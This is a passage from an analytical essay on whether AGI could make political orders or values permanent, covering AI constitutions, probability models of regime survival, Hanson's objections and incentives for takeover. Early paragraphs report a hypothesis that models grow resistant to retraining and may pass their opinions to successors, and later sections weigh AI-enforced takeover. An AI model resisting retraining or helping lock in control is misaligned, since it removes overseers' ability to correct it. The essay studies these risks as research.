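A feedback loop can entrench a model's opinions only if developers don't change them, and so far they have often done so. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude was a list of principles from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. During training, the model uses the constitution to criticise and revise its own answers. The 2026 version adds fuller guidance on character as well as absolute prohibitions, such as one on giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. It also forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026).

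Even the prohibitions in Claude's constitution are open to revision. Anthropic's summary of the text, *Claude's new constitution*, refers to "our current list of hard constraints". OpenAI describes its Model Spec, a similar document that sets out how its models should behave, as "an evolving document" that "has evolved substantially" since the first version in 2024. The company has a process for changing individual parts as it learns from how people use its models.

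The blogger thezvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is "very obviously too early" to make Anthropic's text difficult to amend. He considers the text at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions people have ever asked, and he expects circumstances to change rapidly. MacAskill recommended delay out of the same worry about settling values too early, but thezvi applies it to a document that a company can still rewrite.

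Rewriting a document is easier than changing a model that has already learned from it. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that models' preferences will become harder to change as the models become more competent and more aware of their situation. It predicts that this shift will be sudden, which researchers could test by looking for an abrupt break in measurements of a model's behaviour. It also predicts that, beyond some point, reversing a model's refusal to do something will take increasing effort. If retraining took no more effort than before, that would count against this last prediction. Developers could still replace a model that resisted retraining, provided the old model had no power to stop them.

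Older models may influence their replacements. The web edition of *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, lists "several Claude models" among the contributors. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and other people worked on it too, so models are far from shaping their successors on their own. But if models took over more of this work, their opinions could pass from one generation to the next without anyone deciding that they should.

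Developers also say they oppose concentrated power. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". In its principles of April 2026, OpenAI likewise proposes giving everyone access to AI and resisting its use to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). Both statements are about how many people hold power, and neither mentions whether those people could make their position irreversible.

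A billion people could use the same chatbot while one company decided its values. Qiu and colleagues' model is similar in that everyone consults a single AI. Competing chatbots with different values would make it harder for one set of opinions to dominate, unless they all learned from much the same text.

Published values may also not apply to the systems that matter most for a coup. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it has "some models built for specialized uses that don't fully fit this constitution". In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that the constitution played no part in this dispute, because Anthropic acknowledged that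 the document does not govern military uses. The company's managers made the decision to refuse, and a government that could replace them or build its own model would not need their consent. An army of machines would refuse an unlawful order only if somebody had trained the military version to do so.

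## If lock-in is possible, how likely is it?

Every political order in history has ended or changed greatly, including many whose rulers meant them to last forever. Anyone who thinks a future order could last a million years has to explain why it would be different.

If a regime has the same chance *h* of ending each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is

(1 − h)ⁿ

If h, the chance that the regime ends in any given year, is 1 per cent, the regime has an even chance of lasting 69 years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand. For an even chance of lasting a million years, h would have to be about 7 in 10 million, more than 14,000 times lower.

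History shows roughly what h, the yearly risk that a regime ends, has been without AGI. How far that counts against lock-in depends on how sure one is that AGI would not change h. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent confident that AGI would leave h at 1 per cent, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lower h to 1 in 10 million. The reader should give a regime about a 9 per cent chance of lasting a million years, because it would probably survive that long at the lower h and would have practically no chance at the higher one. Averaging the two values of h first would be a mistake, because the result is a yearly risk of 0.9 per cent, at which a regime would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

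### Can the causes of change be removed?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* answers the historical objection by listing what has destabilised states in the past: foreign intervention, ageing and death, internal rebellion, and technological or social changes that favour new values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that each of these could stop mattering, so past instability is not strong evidence that stability is impossible. They also point out that a world government has not been technologically feasible for long, so it means little that nobody has established one.

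New technology changes societies less directly than an invasion or a coup does. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, which people probably became more willing to accept as a result. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such changes to stop mattering at technological maturity, or sooner if one side becomes so dominant that its rivals could not recover through a new invention.

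Karnofsky adds two less obvious causes of change. No government has ever been able to monitor or control most of what happens in its territory, and most modern governments want to improve things rather than preserve them. Technology could weaken both causes. Surveillance keeps getting better, and a very advanced society might have little left to improve, so its leaders might decide to keep things as they are.

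This reply faces a difficulty because removing most of the causes is not enough. Suppose a regime's yearly risk of 1 per cent comprises 0.4 points from foreign powers, 0.3 from its own officials, 0.2 from new technology and 0.1 from everything else. If it eliminates the first three completely, it has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million, it must also eliminate more than 99.9 per cent of the remaining risk, which comes largely from things nobody has thought of. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that their list is complete.

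We could not settle the question in any useful time by watching institutions survive. If a thousand AGI-run institutions each went a century without failing, we could conclude only, by the usual statistical rule, that h is probably below about 3 in 100,000 per year. At that rate, an institution has an even chance of lasting about 23,000 years.

Better evidence would come from testing the causes separately. If removing a cause of change makes regimes last much longer, states that lacked that cause should have outlived the others. Sandberg's study of dictators was a test of this kind, and its result was evidence against lock-in, because it implied that abolishing ageing would add only four years to the average dictator's rule. For AGI, researchers could check whether systems keep their goals through years of learning while people try hard to subvert them, and whether failures keep getting rarer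 as developers add safeguards. The experiments on goal drift described earlier have begun this work on a small scale and have so far found drift.

### An event that could happen in any year

Another argument is that lock-in is nearly certain given enough time. The main consideration in Forethought's paper is that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. Karnofsky makes the same point about societies that want to stay open. They keep getting new chances to change their minds, while a society that wants lock-in may need only a few years to make it permanent. Forethought also cites earlier discussions of how likely value lock-in is, including essays by Christiano (2014) and Brian Tomasik (2020).

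If the chance of entering a stable state is 0.1 per cent each year, it is about 10 per cent over a century, 63 per cent over a thousand years and more than 99.99 per cent over ten thousand. MacAskill's estimate of more than 10 per cent for this century implies about the same yearly rate. The 0.3 per cent that 80,000 Hours gave for stable totalitarianism, a narrower event, implies a much lower one. If that lower rate stayed constant, the probability of stable totalitarianism would reach 50 per cent after about 23,000 years.

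So far this assumes that nobody ever leaves the stable state. Let q be the yearly chance of entering it and h the yearly chance of leaving. If s is the long-run share of time that a society spends there, entries and exits must balance:

q × (1 − s) = h × s

so that

s = q / (q + h)

If q is 0.1 per cent, the share is 9 per cent when h is 1 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when h is one in a million. The table shows how quickly a society that starts out open approaches these figures.

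| Yearly chance of leaving (h) | Chance of being in the state after 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 63% | 99.9% |

The long-run result depends almost entirely on h, the quantity in dispute. A state with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year is an ordinary regime, and calling it locked in is misleading. The argument from repeated chances therefore cannot rebut the historical objection, because it depends on the assumption that some very durable state can be reached.

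If a durable regime is possible, it need not be easy to enter. In a hypothetical world, fragile regimes have a 1 per cent chance of arising each year and, once in place, a 1 per cent chance of ending each year. A durable kind has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising each year but lasts a million years on average. Over a long enough period, this world is under the durable kind about 83 per cent of the time, because fragile regimes soon end while durable ones last. The first durable regime would take about 200,000 years on average to arise.

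The chance of entry might not stay constant either. If q starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century, the total chance of ever entering the stable state is only about 18 per cent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that if many stable states are fairly likely now and later become permanently very unlikely, something must be keeping them unlikely, so the society has already stabilised at least one thing about itself. This is right, but that thing could be just a lasting habit of dividing power. That would be lock-in under their broad definition, though it would leave most values free to change.

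None of this establishes when lock-in will happen. In the first column of the table, cutting h from 1 per cent to one in a million raises the figure for the next hundred years only from 6 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Otherwise the figure depends on the value assumed for q. Anyone making a claim about this century therefore needs a reason to think that q is high now, such as the arrival of AGI.

Karnofsky offers one such reason: digital people could run much faster than humans, so a great deal could happen before 2100. A society that ran a hundred times faster for the last ten years of the century would live through a thousand years of its own time. But a faster society would also have more chances to overthrow its rulers. At that speed, an order with a one in a million chance of ending in each year of its own time would have an even chance of ending within about 7,000 calendar years.

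### Hanson on rivals and decay

Hanson gives several reasons to think that h will stay high. His November 2018 post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* begins with the fact that billions of years of competition produced today's world. Natural selection has favoured organisms that make later organisms resemble them, and something similar has happened to nations, religions and firms. Anyone who tries to control the distant future should therefore expect rivals to have their own plans and to try to undermine everyone else's, in a contest that most competitors lose.

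He also notes that investments have long earned more than the growth rate of the economy, so a patient organisation could buy influence over the future cheaply. An organisation that started with a millionth of the world's wealth, earned 2 percentage points more than growth and reinvested everything would own about 2 per cent after 500 years, roughly a 20,000-fold increase in its share. He finds it puzzling that nations, religions and firms do not seem to save anything like this much.

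Hanson considers three explanations: human genes still control how much our cultures care about the future, people are bad at long-term planning, or cultures have not yet learned to trust groups of people with long-term plans and assets. He leans towards the last. Cultures have instead put their effort into things that are harder to steal or mismanage, such as teaching their beliefs to children and converting outsiders.

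This is good evidence that human institutions are bad at carrying out their founders' wishes over centuries. It is much weaker evidence about institutions run by AGI, since a loyal AGI would not steal the endowment or lose interest in the founders' plans. But every rival could use loyal AGIs too, so the contest might continue among more patient competitors.

In his 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, Hanson argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations don't have to die, yet their values often change greatly. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". Of the scenarios MacAskill mentions, Hanson thinks only Bostrom's, in which one AI quickly outgrows the rest of the world, comes close to producing permanent control.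 Hanson had long doubted that this would happen.

Another of Hanson's posts, *Will World Government Rot?*, explains what he means by rot. As programmers add features to a program and adapt it to new machines, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each further change then takes more work, until somebody discards the program and writes a new one. Legal systems also become more tangled with age, although rulers occasionally simplify them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. Empires rise and fall too, and in a note from December 2023, Hanson adds a new study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

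If world governments decay in this way, h would rise over time, whereas MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity requires it to fall. An order with a constant yearly risk of ending of 0.1 per cent would have an even chance of lasting about 690 years. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent but grew each year by 1 per cent of its previous level, that figure would drop to a little over 200 years.

However, rot does not always destroy the system it affects. Hanson cites research showing that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to disappear in a given year than young ones. Old programs disappear because somebody writes a better one, but a world government might not allow anyone to create a replacement for it. If that government became too rigid to change and had no competitors, rot might make its policies last longer while making life under it worse. Caplan had suggested something similar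 about stagnation.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's proposal to store an unchanged original also deals with part of the problem. Software rots because people keep modifying it, so a stored original doesn't rot. But people modify software because the world around it changes, and an unmodified original might no longer be fit for its job. Rot therefore threatens an order that allows progress more than one that forbids it.

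### Can competition between powers end?

Karnofsky accepted much of Hanson's point about rivals. He thought military competition between societies was the least likely to disappear of all the sources of change he listed, because a government with complete control at home could still face an attack from abroad. He gave three ways it might end anyway. Whoever first automated scientific research might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries and take control of the Earth. The major powers, fearing this, might agree to divide the galaxy between them. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

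Only the first of these relies on the kind of sudden takeover that Hanson doubts, so he was too quick to say that nothing else could produce lasting control. Karnofsky presents all three as possibilities and does not say how likely they are.

Hanson also expects any civilisation from Earth to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so he says "forever just isn't at issue here". But a billion years is still a thousand times longer than the lock-in argument requires.

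Hanson leaves some room for permanent government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government modeled on any existing form "probably wouldn't last long". He makes an exception for futarchy, his own proposal, under which people would choose goals and betting markets would pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy that aimed to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents content might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging. So Hanson's doubts are partly about how badly present institutions work, and better institutions would weaken those doubts, with or without AGI.

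### Would everyone end up with the same values?

Even a very durable order might not depend on anything people do now. There are two main reasons to think every starting point might eventually lead to similar values.

Moral reflection might bring societies that start far apart to agree, if there are moral facts that careful thinkers tend to discover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention another possibility, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. A big enough universe may contain many distant civilisations that reason much as we do. If we compromise with their values, that is evidence that they will compromise with ours. Civilisations that accepted this reasoning might all pursue roughly the same mixture of goals without ever meeting.

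In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in Forethought's series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that we should not expect most people to converge on the right moral view and act on it. They put more hope in bargains between people whose values still differ.

Present agreement is a poor guide to what people would agree on after long reflection. Someone who wants to maximize happiness and someone who wants humans to live traditional lives on an unspoiled Earth can both support a cure for malaria today. If each controlled a galaxy, the first might fill it with blissful digital minds and the second might leave it empty. Much of what people now agree on, such as health, peace and prosperity, is useful for almost any goal, so they may stop agreeing once everyone has plenty of all three.

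People can also agree about what is right and still not do it. A ruler convinced that he ought to share power might keep it anyway. And, as with Yudkowsky's proposal, the result of reflection may depend on which arguments people hear first.

Convergence would also take time, and something would have to prevent lock-in until it was complete. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposals for a long reflection lasting anywhere from centuries to a million years. An institution protecting that reflection would need a yearly risk of failure below about 7 in 100,000 to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years.

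Even partial convergence would matter, though. If nine out of ten likely winners would eventually reach the same values, it would make much less difference which of them won, but a great deal would still depend on whether the winner was willing to reflect at all.

Competition between many groups could also lead every starting point to similar values, because the most successful values would spread to everyone without anybody having to choose the outcome. In his review, Hanson complains that MacAskill mixes up this kind of selection with a single power freezing its own values. Hanson relied on the idea of selection in 2008, when he argued that we can foresee the world a million years from now only if our descendants have long since run into hard limits, such as the speed of light. Karnofsky calls the result of such selection "predictable competitive dynamics". In the version he attributes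 to Hanson, the population grows until everybody has to work nearly all the time to survive.

This future would be highly predictable. Individual rulers would come and go, and influencing one of them would have no lasting effect.

AGI might stop selection from favouring particular values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AGIs might be equally good at acquiring resources whatever their final goals, so one that wanted beautiful cities could expand first and build them later. Selection would still put pressure on values that attach great importance to the near future, because a group that wanted its cities now would fall behind, but it would leave many other values in place.

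The argument from repeated chances also works for competition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count it as a lock-in event if many independent groups set off for the stars in different directions and nobody can ever coordinate them again. Hanson's 1998 model likewise suggested that such a race would be very hard to stop once it had begun. If both a permanent regime and a permanent race are possible, the question is which comes first. With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent for the regime and 0.3 per cent for the race, the regime comes first in a quarter of cases:

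0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25

People today might be able to change those chances. Karnofsky argues that if this century determines whether the future is locked in, settled by competition or left open, then this century has an enormous influence on the long run whichever outcome we get. This reply supports the contingency premise only if nothing later overturns that outcome. An open future would need lasting protection against both lock-in and being settled by competition.

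### Who would want a permanent order?

The chance of lock-in depends partly on how many people want it. Past dictators wished to rule for ever, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the desire for lock-in is much more common. Anyone who cares about the future may be tempted to limit how far it strays from what they value. A libertarian group might want permanent limits on interfering with other people's freedom. People who have no idea what the best future is might still want to guarantee good conditions for working it out. And nearly everybody might agree that certain things should never happen even once, such as the use of a weapon that could destroy civilisation.

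Fear of rivals can also lead people to attempt lock-in when they would rather not. Say a faction values an open future at 100, its own permanent rule at 80, and a rival's permanent rule at 0. If it could trust everyone else, it would leave the future open. But if it holds back and there is a probability *p* that the rival takes over, its expected value is

100 × (1 − p)

This is less than 80 whenever p is above 20 per cent. So a faction that was sure of succeeding would lock in its own values once it thought the rival had more than a 20 per cent chance of doing the same. The rival can reason the same way, and each side's preparations would raise the other's estimate of p.

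Cost might not deter people much. An economy a hundred times as productive as today's could spend half its output on keeping order and still leave people fifty times as rich as they are today. People who only want a comfortable life would hardly notice the expense. Those who want as much as possible of something, and care as much about the distant future as about the present, would have an even stronger reason to pay, since they would care mainly about how people use the resources of space.

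Stability would not always require much effort, either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think values might stabilize by default in a world where people no longer aged, inventors had nothing major left to discover, and anybody could easily give an AGI any goal without making it less competent. Most of the shocks that now change people's values would be gone.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede, however, that almost everyone might refuse to set up something they could never change. Agreement among several powers would be harder still. If a permanent world order needed the consent of five major powers, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about 3 per cent of the time. But a takeover needs only one willing power. If each of the five had an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to attempt one, there would be about a 41 per cent chance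 that at least one was. Most attempts might fail, and the powers would influence one another's decisions. Even so, refusal and disagreement do much more to prevent a permanent order that everyone accepts than one imposed by force.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman speculate that AGI might make agreement easier. Countries often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all because none can be sure the others will keep their word. Jointly designed AGIs could enforce a compromise, much like the treaties MacAskill describes, but each country would have to trust the AGIs with weapons that could defeat its own army.

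The countries could reach lock-in gradually, by making one rule permanent after another over several hundred years. People who would have voted against lock-in at every stage could still end up with it, because no single stage would have looked like the decision that locked in the future.
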